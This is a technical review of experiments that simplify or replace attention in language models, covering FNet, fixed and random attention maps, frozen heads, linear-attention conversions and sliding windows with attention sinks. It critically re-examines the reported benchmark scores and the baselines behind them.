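Every output is a weighted sum of all the tokens, and the weights depend only on the positions $n$ and $k$. FNet applies the same operation across the components of each vector and keeps the real part of the result. The operation has no learned parameters.

The team built three more encoders for comparison. One mixes positions and vector components through two learned matrices, another uses two fixed random matrices, and the last has no token mixing. They pretrained each one as BERT was, on filling in missing words, and then fine-tuned it on the GLUE tasks. The table gives some of the scores. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in STS-B, how similar two sentences are.

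| Token mixing | SST, two-way | QNLI | MultiNLI, matched | STS-B | GLUE average | Missing words guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention (BERT) | 93 | 91 | 84 | 89 | 83.3 | 68% |
| Learned matrices | 94 | 80 | 74 | 67 | 77.0 | 62% |
| Fourier transform (FNet) | 95 | 80 | 72 | 79 | 76.7 | 58% |
| Random matrices | 76 | 61 | 51 | 4 | 56.6 | 26% |
| None | 48 | 52 | 34 | failed | 49.3 | 13% |
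| Fourier, with attention in the last two layers | 94 | 88 | 78 | 86 | 80.6 | 63% |

The encoder without mixing shows how much of a score comes from the parts that all the models share. Although those parts hold 83 million of BERT's 112 million parameters, this encoder scored far below BERT, and Lee-Thorp and colleagues concluded that token mixing is critical. The comparison also makes FNet's result look weaker. FNet reaches 92 percent of BERT's average score, the figure in the paper's summary, but closes 81 percent of the gap between the encoder without mixing and BERT.

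This baseline is weaker than it needed to be. In the code printed with the paper, the classifier reads only the vector at the first position, where BERT puts the same marker for every text. Without token mixing, nothing from the text can reach that marker, so the encoder must give the same answer to every item. That explains why it scores near one half on two-way tasks and fails on STS-B, where the score is a correlation and a constant answer has none. In the pooling experiments described earlier, a plain average of word vectors scored 84.3 percent on two-way SST, even though those models did not mix tokens until the last step. The comparison therefore shows that the classifier needs information from the text, but it does not show how many layers need to mix tokens.

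The failed task, STS-B, also distorts the averages, because the no-mixing encoder's 49.3 leaves it out while the random encoder's 56.6 includes a score of 4 on it. On the tasks that every encoder completed, the averages are 82.6 for BERT, 78.3 for learned matrices, 76.4 for FNet, 63.1 for random matrices and 49.3 for no mixing. On these averages, the random encoder's share of the gap recovered rises from 21 to 42 percent.

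The gap between these encoders varies greatly by task. Both kinds of structured fixed mixing match BERT on sentiment, but BERT leads by 10 to 12 points on QNLI and MultiNLI, which require comparing two sentences. Small differences mean little because the team picked the best of several runs using the same data on which they report scores.

Guessing missing words separates the encoders more clearly than the GLUE average does. The smaller BERT guessed 68 percent of the words correctly, while a larger FNet with more than twice as many parameters guessed 63 percent, so size does not explain BERT's lead. On Long-Range Arena, a collection of tasks with long inputs, a transformer and FNet scored almost the same, averaging 55.8 and 55.3 percent.

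### Six substitutes for attention

FNet is an encoder, so its outputs depend on later tokens, which a model that predicts the next word must not use. In October 2025, Xue and colleagues, whose network without mixing came up at the start, moved the experiment to next-word prediction. They used the design of Qwen2.5, an open language model, and trained versions with about 500 million parameters and 24 layers on 15 billion tokens. All versions have the same number of parameters, so differences in score can't come from size.

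The standard version uses full attention, which in matrix form turns the current token vectors $H$ into the output

$$O = AV, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad Q = HW^{Q},\; K = HW^{K},\; V = HW^{V}$$

where the matrices $W$ are learned and the softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one. Each substitute changes one part of this recipe.

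*No mixing* drops $A$ and passes each token's vector separately through a small network, $O = F_3(\mathrm{SiLU}(F_1 H) \odot F_2 H)$, where $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_3$ are learned linear layers, SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function, and $\odot$ multiplies component by component.

*Taylor attention* keeps the queries and keys but replaces the exponential inside the softmax with the first three terms of its Taylor series, $e^{s} \approx 1 + s + s^2/2$. The sums over earlier tokens can then be kept as running totals, so this is a form of linear attention.

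*Self-weighted mixing* also uses running totals, but gives each token a weight that depends on that token alone:

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_j}}, \qquad s_j = \frac{q_j k_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The weights vary with the text, but a later token cannot select particular information from earlier tokens. It receives the same blend as any other token, updated for the tokens in between.

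The two *fixed maps* take queries and keys from a sequence that has nothing to do with the input. The model runs this reference sequence through its own layers to get vectors $X$, and computes

$$Q = XW^{Q},\quad K = XW^{K},\quad V = HW^{V}$$

The attention map $A$ is then the same for every text. In one version the reference sequence is made of random vectors, and in the other it is a single 2,048-token passage from the web. Training still shapes the layers and matrices that produce both maps, so neither is random in the way FNet's random matrices were.

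*Raw-embedding attention* computes queries and keys from the current text's word vectors before any layer has processed them. The attention map varies with the text, but the queries and keys contain no information about each word's context.

### A good average and a collapse on LAMBADA

The team tested the models on seven multiple-choice tasks without giving them solved examples. They also measured perplexity on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, and accuracy on LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, which people can usually guess only after reading the whole passage. The table gives results for models that use the substitute in every layer and for hybrids that use it in the odd-numbered layers and standard attention in the rest.

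| Mixing | Every layer: average accuracy | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | Every other layer: average accuracy | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 51.9 | 38.1 | 22.9 | | | |
| Taylor attention | 50.2 | 47.9 | 18.5 | 51.6 | 39.4 | 23.7 |
| Fixed map, one text | 50.0 | 79.1 | 1.4 | 52.6 | 38.5 | 20.3 |
| Raw-embedding attention | 49.4 | 79.9 | 3.3 | 51.8 | 38.7 | 23.8 |
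| Fixed map, random vectors | 48.0 | 84.8 | 1.3 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 22.0 |
| No mixing | 40.0 | 993.5 | 0.0 | 48.7 | 45.8 | 20.8 |
| Self-weighted mixing | 39.3 | over 9,000 | 0.0 | 52.9 | 39.4 | 23.8 |

Take the fixed map from one text, used in every layer. Its average accuracy is 50.0/51.9, or 96 percent, of the standard model's. With the model without mixing as the floor, the share of the gap recovered is

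$$\frac{50.0 - 40.0}{51.9 - 40.0} = 84\%$$

Either figure suggests that a language model could do nearly as well with attention that does not depend on the input text. On LAMBADA, though, the floor is zero and the share is 1.4/22.9, or 6 percent.

WikiText falls in between, though much nearer the multiple-choice result. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error, so the fair comparison is between logarithms, which are 6.90 for no mixing, 4.37 for the fixed map and 3.64 for standard attention. The fixed map closes 78 percent of the gap between no mixing and standard attention, but its perplexity is still twice that of standard attention, a very large difference for a language model.

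The team also computed WikiText perplexity for contexts of 128 to 2,048 tokens. As the context grew, the standard model's perplexity fell from 69.9 to 38.1 and the fixed map's from 100.5 to 79.1. Most of the fixed map's improvement came within the first few hundred tokens. This suggests that a single map used for every text can learn that recent words usually matter, which helps with grammar and common phrases. It probably can't learn where a name appeared in a particular passage, which LAMBADA often requires.

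Raw-embedding attention does hardly better on LAMBADA, at 3.3 percent, so weights that depend on the input are not enough. One likely reason is that attention often needs to find the word that followed an earlier mention of the current word. The key at that position must then contain information about the preceding word, and a raw word vector contains none.

### Where the average comes from

The seven tasks contribute very unequally to the gap between 51.9 and 40.0. The table compares the standard model with two simple rules. The last column shows the score of standard attention minus the score from always giving the most common answer.

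| Task | Guessing | Commonest answer | Standard attention | Standard error | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science exams) | 25.0 | 25.0 | 60.2 | 1.5 | +35.2 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25.0 | 25.7 | 41.5 | 1.0 | +15.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50.0 | 50.5 | 60.9 | 1.1 | +10.4 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 50.0 | 56.0 | 63.0 | 4.9 | +7.0 |
| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 25.0 | 28.3 | 0.4 | +3.3 |
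| RTE | 50.0 | 52.7 | 53.1 | 3.0 | +0.4 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 50.0 | 62.2 | 56.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 |
| Average | 39.3 | 42.4 | 51.9 | | +9.5 |

Xue and colleagues report an average of 39.9 for both simple rules, but averaging their columns gives 39.3 for guessing and 42.4 for always choosing the most common answer. The model without mixing scores 40.0, slightly better than guessing but worse than always choosing the most common answer. If that rule is used as the floor, the share of the gap that the fixed map closes drops from 84 to 80 percent.

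On BoolQ, always answering "yes" would score 62.2 percent, more than either the standard model (56.6) or the fixed map (59.0), so the fixed map's lead means little. The model without mixing scored 37.8 percent, which is the share of "no" answers, so it must have answered "no" every time. Self-weighted mixing got the same score. On RTE, the model without mixing scored 52.7 percent, the share of the most common answer. HellaSwag is almost as uninformative, since 28.3 percent is far below the roughly 47 percent that Llama 3.2 1B, a larger model, reached without the passage.

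SciQ accounts for over half of the standard model's total lead over always choosing the most common answer. On this task, the model with the fixed map answers 51.2 percent of questions correctly, against 60.2 percent for the standard model. The fixed map recovers 74 percent of the standard model's gain over the model without mixing, and the map from random vectors recovers 60 percent. These losses are large, but they look smaller when SciQ is combined with the other six tasks.

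COPA and RTE add noise to the seven-task average but little signal. They have few questions, and together they account for about 86 percent of its variance. If the tasks are independent, the average has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The 1.9-point gap between standard attention and the fixed map is then about 1.5 standard errors of the difference, too small to separate the two. SciQ separates them by about four standard errors, and LAMBADA by an obviously large margin.

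These errors do not include variation between training runs. Another of the team's experiments suggests how much small changes can affect the scores. The team trained a standard model, again with about 500 million parameters and 15 billion tokens, using grouped-query attention, a common efficiency measure in which several queries share one set of keys and values. It averaged 50.0 percent, the same as the fixed map. Its BoolQ score was 49.6 percent, seven points below the other standard model's, but its LAMBADA accuracy was the same, at 22.9 percent.

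Larger models did not make the multiple-choice tasks better tests. The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens, and the standard one scored 56.4 on BoolQ and 52.7 on RTE. The model with the map from random vectors averaged 51.0 percent on the multiple-choice tasks, against 54.2 for standard attention, but its LAMBADA accuracy was 3.8 percent against 28.9, and its WikiText perplexity was 54.9 against 27.6.

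Self-weighted mixing did perform better in the larger model. At 500 million parameters it scored no better than guessing, which Xue and colleagues took as a sign that models need something close to the standard formula if they use it in every layer. At 1.7 billion it trained successfully and averaged 51.1 percent. Its LAMBADA score of 8.1 percent was twice that of the map from random vectors. The larger model follows a newer design, Qwen3, which normalizes queries and keys. The team credits this normalization with keeping the scores inside the softmax from growing out of control, since some had exceeded 1,000 in the smaller model. The earlier result was therefore mostly a failure to train and is little evidence about the formula.

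### Hybrids, and what happens without their simple layers

In the right half of the results table, by contrast, replacing attention in every other layer hurts performance little on any measure, whatever the replacement. Self-weighted mixing, the worst substitute when used throughout, gives the best average of all, at 52.9 percent. Four of the six hybrids come within a point of standard attention on LAMBADA or exceed it. The clearest exceptions are the hybrid with the fixed map from one text, at 20.3 percent, and the one with no mixing in half its layers, at 20.8 percent. The hybrid with no mixing also has the worst perplexity of the group, 45.8.

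To test whether the simple layers contribute anything, the team then deleted the odd-numbered layers from the trained hybrids and evaluated the rest without further training. Average accuracy fell to between 37.5 and 39.8 percent, LAMBADA accuracy fell to zero, and WikiText perplexity rose to between 20,000 and two million. They concluded that even layers that perform badly on their own contribute when combined with standard ones.

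The collapse is weak evidence for that. Each layer learned during training to work on the output of the one before it, so removing half of the layers would probably badly damage most networks. The missing control is a model trained from the start with only the standard layers, which could have adapted. The hybrid whose odd layers do no mixing is a partial substitute. Compared with it, the hybrid that uses the fixed map from one text has lower perplexity (38.5 against 45.8) and higher average accuracy (52.6 against 48.7), so the map does help, though not on LAMBADA, where the two hybrids are within the noise of each other.

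The number of standard attention layers a hybrid needs depends on the test. The team tried nine arrangements, each replacing different layers. Standard attention in every fourth layer was enough to keep accuracy competitive. With standard attention only in the last layer, or only in the first and last, a model using the map from random vectors scored about as well as the standard attention model on the main measures, but its LAMBADA accuracy dropped to zero. Someone who looked only at the multiple-choice average would have concluded that one or two attention layers are enough.

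Xue and colleagues conclude that token mixing is indispensable and that its dependence on the input "can be substantially relaxed". The claim about mixing rests on their model without any, which had a perplexity of 993.5 at every context length. The claim is true almost by construction, because a model without mixing cannot use any token before the current one. The hybrid without mixing in half its layers shows that the claim holds for the network as a whole but not for each layer.

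The evidence that language models can do without input-dependent weights is weaker for models with fixed maps in every layer. These models keep over 92 percent of standard attention's average accuracy, but always giving the most common answer keeps 82 percent. Their perplexity and LAMBADA results both count against the claim. The hybrids are much better evidence, but for the narrower claim that a network of this size can do without input-dependent weights in many of its layers if other layers have them. All of the hybrids are far smaller than production models, the scale at which MiniMax has compared full and reduced attention.

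### Random, learned and partly frozen maps

Unlike a fixed map, standard attention trains its queries and keys and computes its weights from the text. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* separates these differences by testing both MixiT, which mixes tokens through a random matrix, and Frozen-QK, which computes queries and keys from the text in the usual way but through untrained random matrices, so its weights still depend on the input.

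| Model | WikiText, log perplexity | FineWeb-Edu (web text), log perplexity | Retrieval accuracy | Yelp, two-way accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.78 | 3.05 | 100% | 90.55% |
| Frozen-QK | 3.07 | 3.16 | 97.01% | 90.86% |
| MixiT | 3.73 | 4.08 | 11.24% | 92.56% |

In the retrieval task, the model reads up to 30 pairs of symbols, then the first symbol of one pair, and must give the second. Frozen-QK nearly solves it and MixiT can't, so attention weights that depend on the input matter far more for this task than trained queries and keys. Frozen-QK also does better than MixiT at language modeling. If the reported scores use natural logarithms, MixiT's perplexity on WikiText is about 2.6 times the standard model's, and Frozen-QK's is about 1.3 times.

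The study proposes using MixiT's score to test whether a task needs reasoning over the context. The Yelp result shows a limit of that test. MixiT scored 92.6 percent, two points above the standard transformer, which shows that a model can reach that score without input-dependent mixing. But both models were trained from scratch, and both fell short of the 93.6 percent that an average of word vectors reached in the earlier comparison. Fine-tuned BERT reaches 97.7 percent. Since the transformer couldn't reach that either, comparing it with MixiT doesn't show whether the remaining five points require input-dependent mixing.

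Learned fixed weights do better than random ones. Badger and Roland (2026), in *Toeplitz MLP Mixers are Low Complexity, Information-Rich Sequence Models*, train next-word predictors in which the weight between two tokens depends only on the distance between them, so that

$$y_i = b_i + \sum_{j \le i} t_{i-j}\, x_j$$

with learned numbers $t$ and $b$. This needs one number per distance, where a full table would need one for every pair of positions, and it permits a fast computation through the Fourier transform. Trained on 10 billion tokens of web text with contexts of 512 to 1,024 tokens, these models reached a lower loss than three cheaper alternatives to full attention: Mamba, a recurrent design with a fixed-size state, Hyena, which uses long learned filters, and transformers with a limited attention window. They did not beat the ordinary transformer.

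Xue and colleagues compare models with the same number of parameters, whereas Badger and Roland compare models that use the same compute and memory. Badger and Roland's mixing needs less of both than attention does, so their network can be about twice as wide as a transformer that uses the same resources. Their comparison therefore shows which architecture performs better on given hardware, and a design can come out ahead even if its mixing is worse. When Badger and Roland froze the distance weights at random values, training became much less efficient, which is consistent with the poor results of FNet's random matrices and MixiT.

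Other designers have gone back to weights that depend on the input. *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) lists several successors to attention whose weights stay fixed after training, and contrasts them with HyperMixer, which uses a second network to generate its mixing weights from the text. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Caracal*, adapt the Fourier approach to next-word prediction. They point out that the transform offers no step at which to hide later tokens, since it never produces a table of weights. Their remedy is to pad the sequence to double length, multiply in the frequency domain, transform back and cut off the excess, which is equivalent to

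$$r_t = \sum_{j=0}^{t} v_j\, g_{t-j}$$

Caracal's formula resembles that of Badger and Roland, except that Caracal computes the filter $g$ from the input. Gan and colleagues consider the fixed weights of the plain Fourier transform too rigid, and also keep a few layers of sliding-window attention.

The most careful evidence on how much of a transformer can do without input-dependent weights comes from single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, train a normal model to the halfway point, measure how much each head's attention pattern varies from text to text, and freeze the heads that vary least. A frozen head keeps its average pattern, stored compactly as

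$$P(i,j) = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha(j) + \rho(i-j)\big)}{Z(i)}, \qquad j \le i$$

where $\alpha$ records a preference for certain positions, such as the sinks at the start of a text, $\rho$ a preference for certain distances, and $Z(i)$ makes the weights add up to one. Training then continues, with the frozen heads still passing along values that depend on the text.

| Model | Quarter of heads frozen | Half of heads frozen |
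|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | perplexity up 0.77% | up 2.49% |
| 1 billion parameters | up 0.51% | up 2.03% |

The figures for the smaller model are averages over three training runs, with standard errors below 0.1 points, so this experiment can detect differences that a multiple-choice average would miss. Freezing a quarter of the heads hurt performance nearly twice as much when the heads were chosen at random, so some heads depend on the text much less than others.

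The timing of the freeze mattered even more. Freezing a quarter of the heads partway through training, at any point from 25 to 60 percent, raised perplexity by about 0.7 percent, but freezing them after training raised it by 8.2 percent. Nearly all of that damage goes away if the rest of the network has time to adjust. Time to adjust would probably also have reduced the damage to the hybrids that collapsed when Xue's team deleted half of their layers, though by an unknown amount.

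Li and colleagues also ran the control that the hybrid experiments lack, by removing heads completely. In the small model, deleting a quarter of the heads, chosen by how much the loss depended on them, gave lower perplexity than freezing a quarter. At one billion parameters, perplexity was nearly the same, at 12.53 with deletion and 12.51 with freezing. When freezing heads does little harm, then, part of the reason is that transformers have more heads than they need. But deleting the same low-variation heads that the team would have frozen gave higher perplexity than freezing them, for the same amount of training text, so those heads were still useful with fixed patterns.

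The fine-tuning results in the same study show no such detail. After fine-tuning on three tasks, every model with frozen heads at 124 million parameters was within 0.8 points of ordinary attention. On one of the tasks, QuALITY, which asks four-option questions about long documents, ordinary attention scored 26.6 percent. Guessing would score about 25 percent, so removing any part of the model would barely change the result, even if that part matters on other tasks.

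## A 64-token attention window compared with linear attention

Most of the networks in the previous section learned their simplified mixing from scratch, which takes a great deal of compute for a model large enough to be useful. Another approach needs less compute. It starts from a trained model, replaces its full attention with linear attention and trains the result briefly. Researchers usually judge these conversions by how much of the original model's benchmark scores they keep. In August 2026, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues reported that, to their knowledge, nobody had compared them with a simpler way to cap memory. They tested one that leaves the weights unchanged and lets each token attend only to the first four tokens and the 60 most recent ones. On the usual tests, this window did about as well as the best conversions without any further training.

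### How conversion works

*LoLCATs* (Zhang, Arora and colleagues, 2024) converts a model to linear attention in two steps. The first freezes the model's weights and trains only the functions $\phi$ that linear attention applies to queries and keys, until linear attention's outputs come close to those of the original attention on the same text. The second swaps in the linear attention and trains small corrections to the attention weights so that the model again predicts the next token well. The two steps use 40 million tokens in total, while earlier conversions used 20 to 100 billion.

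With linear attention alone, their version of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, was the model mentioned earlier that scored only 24.2 percent on MMLU. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept a 64-token window of ordinary attention inside each layer and used linear attention only for older tokens:

$$x_t = \frac{\gamma\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t} a_{t,i}\, v_i + \phi(q_t)\,s_{t-w}}{\gamma\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t} a_{t,i} + \phi(q_t)\,z_{t-w}}$$

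Here $s$ and $z$ are the running totals of linear attention, and the learned number $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two parts. This version scored 52.8 percent.

In *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025) switched off each part in turn in models converted this way to test which one the models' accuracy depends on. The table gives average accuracy on the six multiple-choice tests that conversion papers normally use.

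| Active part | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, full attention | 73.0 | 68.3 |
| Window and linear attention | 71.1 | 65.5 |
| Window only | 71.5 | 65.6 |
| Linear attention only | 34.0 | 34.8 |
| No attention at all | 33.9 | 34.4 |

The linear part by itself scored about as well as random guessing, which averages 33.3 percent on these tests, and removing it did not lower the average score. It did help in some cases, as Llama 3.1 lost about 3 points on MMLU without it. Benfeghoul and colleagues trace the imbalance to the first training step, which trains the two parts only to match the original together, so the window can do most of the matching. When they trained Mistral's linear part alone, it averaged 47.2 percent on its own, compared with 35.4 percent after joint training. *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) reports a similar effect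 in models trained from scratch, where a larger window made performance on long texts worse because the model relied on the window and trained its long-term memory less.

Other conversions have no window. In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) replace the attention in Alibaba's Qwen models with RWKV, a recurrent design that also computes how fast to discard earlier information, and call the results QRWKV. They train each new layer to copy the outputs of the layer it replaces, then train the whole model to copy the original's predictions, and finally train it on longer texts. The process takes 350 to 700 million tokens, and converting a model with 72 billion parameters cost less than $2,000.

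### Why a window needs the first four tokens

Attention weights must add up to one, so the model has to put weight somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant to the current token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) explains that training turns the first tokens into sinks for this unused weight because every later token can attend to them.

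Suppose a model puts 80 percent of a token's attention on the first token and spreads the other 20 percent over the rest. If the window no longer includes the first token, the remaining weights must still add up to one, so each becomes five times as large. The output then depends heavily on tokens that previously had little influence, and this effect repeats across layers.

Xiao and colleagues measured the effect of dropping the first tokens from the attention window on a book of 65,000 tokens. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with a plain window of 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position matters much more than their meaning. The effect was smaller for Falcon-7B, whose perplexity rose only from 12.1 to 17.9 without the first four tokens.

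A plain window is therefore an unfairly weak baseline on any text longer than the window. *STILL* (Meng, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used one in a needle-in-a-haystack test, where a model must find one fact hidden in a long irrelevant text. With 1,000 tokens of text and a 512-token window, the plain window scored 25.2 percent and LoLCATs, which uses linear attention, scored 65.6 percent. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues ran the same test with four sinks in the window, and it scored 69.0 percent, so the comparison with a plain window overstated the gain from linear attention.

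The sinks do not restore access to older text, which can reach a token only by passing through several layers. If a name appears 150 tokens back, a token 100 back can pick it up in one layer, a token 50 back can pick it up in the next, and the current token can get it in a third. But the tokens in between must carry the name before anything in the text shows it will be needed. Training with full attention does little to teach a model this, because the model can always attend to the name directly.

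### Results on six multiple-choice tests

Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues tested the window on eleven models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows each method's score as a percentage of the original model's, averaged over the models with results.

| Method | Training tokens | MMLU kept | Six-test average kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liger-GLA (linear attention and a window) | 20 million | 62.2 | 92.0 |
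| LoLCATs (linear attention and a window) | 40 million | 83.2 | 97.5 |
| Llamba (recurrent) | 8–12 billion | 91.5 | 98.6 |
| QRWKV6 (recurrent) | 350–700 million | 92.4 | 99.1 |
| 64-token window with four sinks | 0 | 93.2 | 99.0 |

Some of these averages do not quite match the separate scores in the study. Averaging those scores gives 85.0 percent on MMLU for LoLCATs and 91.4 for QRWKV6, which puts QRWKV6 just behind Llamba, at 91.7. The 64-token window still ranks first.

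The results for Llama 3.1 8B show where the window loses accuracy.

| Test | Guessing | Original | Window | LoLCATs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five-shot | 25.0 | 65.4 | 60.6 | 54.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 25.0 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 54.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 25.0 | 81.9 | 82.1 | 82.4 |
| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 79.1 |
| PIQA | 50.0 | 78.9 | 79.3 | 81.0 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50.0 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
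| Average | 33.3 | 72.5 | 71.8 | 70.3 |

The 64-token window's whole loss relative to full attention comes from MMLU, the only one of the six tests with solved examples in its prompts, which usually makes them the longest. On the other five tests, none of the eleven models lost more than 1.1 points with the window, so those tests do not distinguish it from full attention.

The percentages kept are plain ratios, with no correction for guessing. A model that guesses keeps 33.3/72.5, or 46 percent, of Llama 3.1's average. Benfeghoul and colleagues measured nearly the same floor, since their models with no attention at all kept 46 to 50 percent. Subtracting chance on MMLU changes the picture for Llama 3.1 as follows:

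$$\text{window: } \frac{60.6-25}{65.4-25} = 88\%, \qquad \text{LoLCATs: } \frac{54.9-25}{65.4-25} = 74\%$$

Without subtracting chance, the 64-token window keeps 93 percent of the original model's score and LoLCATs keeps 84 percent. After subtracting chance, the window is still ahead, but the losses are an eighth for the window and a quarter for LoLCATs. Goldstein and colleagues also subtract chance when they compare conversions.

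### Errors in the comparison

The results for QwQ-32B, a Qwen model trained to reason at length, are probably a mistake. The window's scores equal the original model's to the decimal on all six tests. On the other ten models the window lost 2.8 to 6.2 points on MMLU, and in a later experiment the same window lowered QwQ-32B's score on a mathematics test from 74.0 to 0.1 percent. Either the window was off during the multiple-choice run or someone entered the original model's scores twice. Without QwQ-32B, the window keeps 92.5 percent of the MMLU score and 98.9 percent of the average, so the main result hardly changes.

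The row also affects the claim that the window had the best average in 9 of 11 cases. Another of those nine cases is Llama 2, where the study has no average for the only competitor. Without these two models, the window has the best average in 7 of 9 cases.

A larger problem with the QRWKV comparison is that its scores come from Goldstein and colleagues, who tested MMLU without solved examples. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues list those scores in a five-shot column, next to an original model that was given the examples. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, this makes the window look 2.1 points better than QRWKV7. When each is compared with an original tested the same way, both recover about 92 percent of the original's margin over chance. The window still leads on the larger models, with 94 percent against QRWKV6's 91 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and 95 against 90 for the 72-billion-parameter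 one.

QRWKV7 also keeps more of the original model's MMLU score than the study's average of 86.4 percent suggests. That average combines three models. One has 7 billion parameters, and the study compares it with its teacher, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Another has exactly the scores that Goldstein and colleagues report for a QRWKV6 model. The third, a correctly labeled QRWKV7, kept 91.9 percent even compared with the original's five-shot score.

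Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues also converted three newer models themselves, using three kinds of linear attention and about 100 million tokens. The converted models averaged 46 to 56 percent on the six tests, compared with 61 to 75 percent for the 64-token window, and scored near chance on MMLU. Published conversions do far better, so these results mostly show that a short conversion failed. Goldstein and colleagues used several times as much text and found that limiting training to small corrections generally hurt their models.

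### When the model has to write its answer

In the six tests above, the models only rank the answers they are given by probability. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues also used two tests in which the model writes its own answer: GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with five solved examples in the prompt, and HumanEval, a programming test. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

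| Attention | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 75.6 | 64.0 | 50.8 | 34.8 |
| Window of 64 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 2.7 | 11.0 |
| Window of 128 | 1.7 | 28.7 | 21.9 | 28.0 |
| Window of 256 | 25.4 | 40.2 | 41.9 | 36.6 |
| Window of 512 | 41.7 | 39.6 | 49.2 | 36.0 |
| Converted model | 29.6 (QRWKV7) | 45.1 (QRWKV7) | 0.6 (LoLCATs) | 14.0 (LoLCATs) |

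With the 64-token window, Qwen kept 99 percent of its multiple-choice average but solved none of the mathematics problems, probably because the model can no longer attend directly to the question once it has written about 60 tokens of its solution. GSM8K scores rise steadily as the window grows, which is consistent with this explanation. LoLCATs, which had kept 97 percent of Llama 3.1's multiple-choice average, did even worse on GSM8K than the 64-token window.

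The 512-token window has the best average over both tests for every model in this part of the study. For Qwen2.5-7B, its lead over QRWKV7 is small, 40.7 to 37.4. QRWKV7 scores higher on HumanEval, but that test has too few problems for a five-point difference to mean much. Goldstein and colleagues measured 61.4 percent for QRWKV7 on GSM8K, against 85.9 for the original model. QRWKV7 kept 71 percent of the original's score, while the 512-token window kept 55 percent. The two teams' scores for the original differ by ten points, so their settings must differ too, and it is still unclear whether the window or QRWKV7 does better on this test.

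Goldstein and colleagues found a related weakness in a QRWKV7 conversion of Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. On a set of harder mathematics problems, increasing the answer length limit from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens raised the original model's score from 41.4 to 59.9 percent, but the converted model's score rose only from 25.9 to 27.6 percent.

### Finding a fact in a long text

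The needle-in-a-haystack test measures memory of distant text more directly. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the simplest of the study's three versions of the test. Every method except full attention is limited to 512 tokens of ordinary attention.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Window with four sinks | 69.0 | 33.6 | 19.0 |
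| LoLCATs | 65.6 | 24.6 | 8.8 |
| Liger-GLA | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| STILL | 99.6 | 89.0 | 86.2 |

The window beats LoLCATs and Liger-GLA at every length and on all three versions of the test, but its own scores are poor. If the fact is equally likely to be anywhere in the text, a 512-token window contains it about 50, 25 and 12.5 percent of the time at the three lengths. The window's scores are 19, 9 and 6 points above those percentages, so passing information through the layers helped only a little. With 32 layers and a 512-token window, information could in principle travel about 16,000 tokens, so limited reach does not explain the poor scores.

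*Sliding-window beats linear attention* omits the method in the last row, STILL, from its comparison, although it takes its LoLCATs and Liger-GLA scores from the paper by Meng and colleagues that presents STILL. This method also converts a model to linear attention by training on 40 million tokens. It scores each token by how much the attention around it would change if the token could not attend to itself. The highest-scoring tokens stay available for ordinary attention, and the rest go into the running totals. With a budget of 128 tokens and 500 tokens of text, the model found the fact 63.2 percent of the time using this rule and 18.6 percent of the time when it kept random tokens. The choice of which old tokens to keep therefore matters a great deal, and a window keeps only the newest.

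BABILong, another long-text test, hides the facts of short stories such as "Mary travelled to the office" among passages from books and then asks, for example, where Mary is. Averaged over five kinds of question, Llama 3.1 8B did as follows with a 256-token window:

| Method | Stories alone | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 74 | 70 | 67 | 60 |
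| Window with four sinks | 55 | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| LoLCATs | 56 | 22 | 10 | 3 |

Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues count the window's 15 percent at 4,000 tokens as a recovery of 25 percent, five times as much as LoLCATs. But the study reports no floor, and these questions are partly guessable. The simplest kind asks for one of six places, so random guesses among them would be right about 17 percent of the time, while the window scored 12 percent. The window may lead at this length only because it still answers with the name of a place. On the three kinds of question for which Meng and colleagues give scores in their main results, STILL did much better than the window at 1,000 tokens but slightly worse at 4,000.

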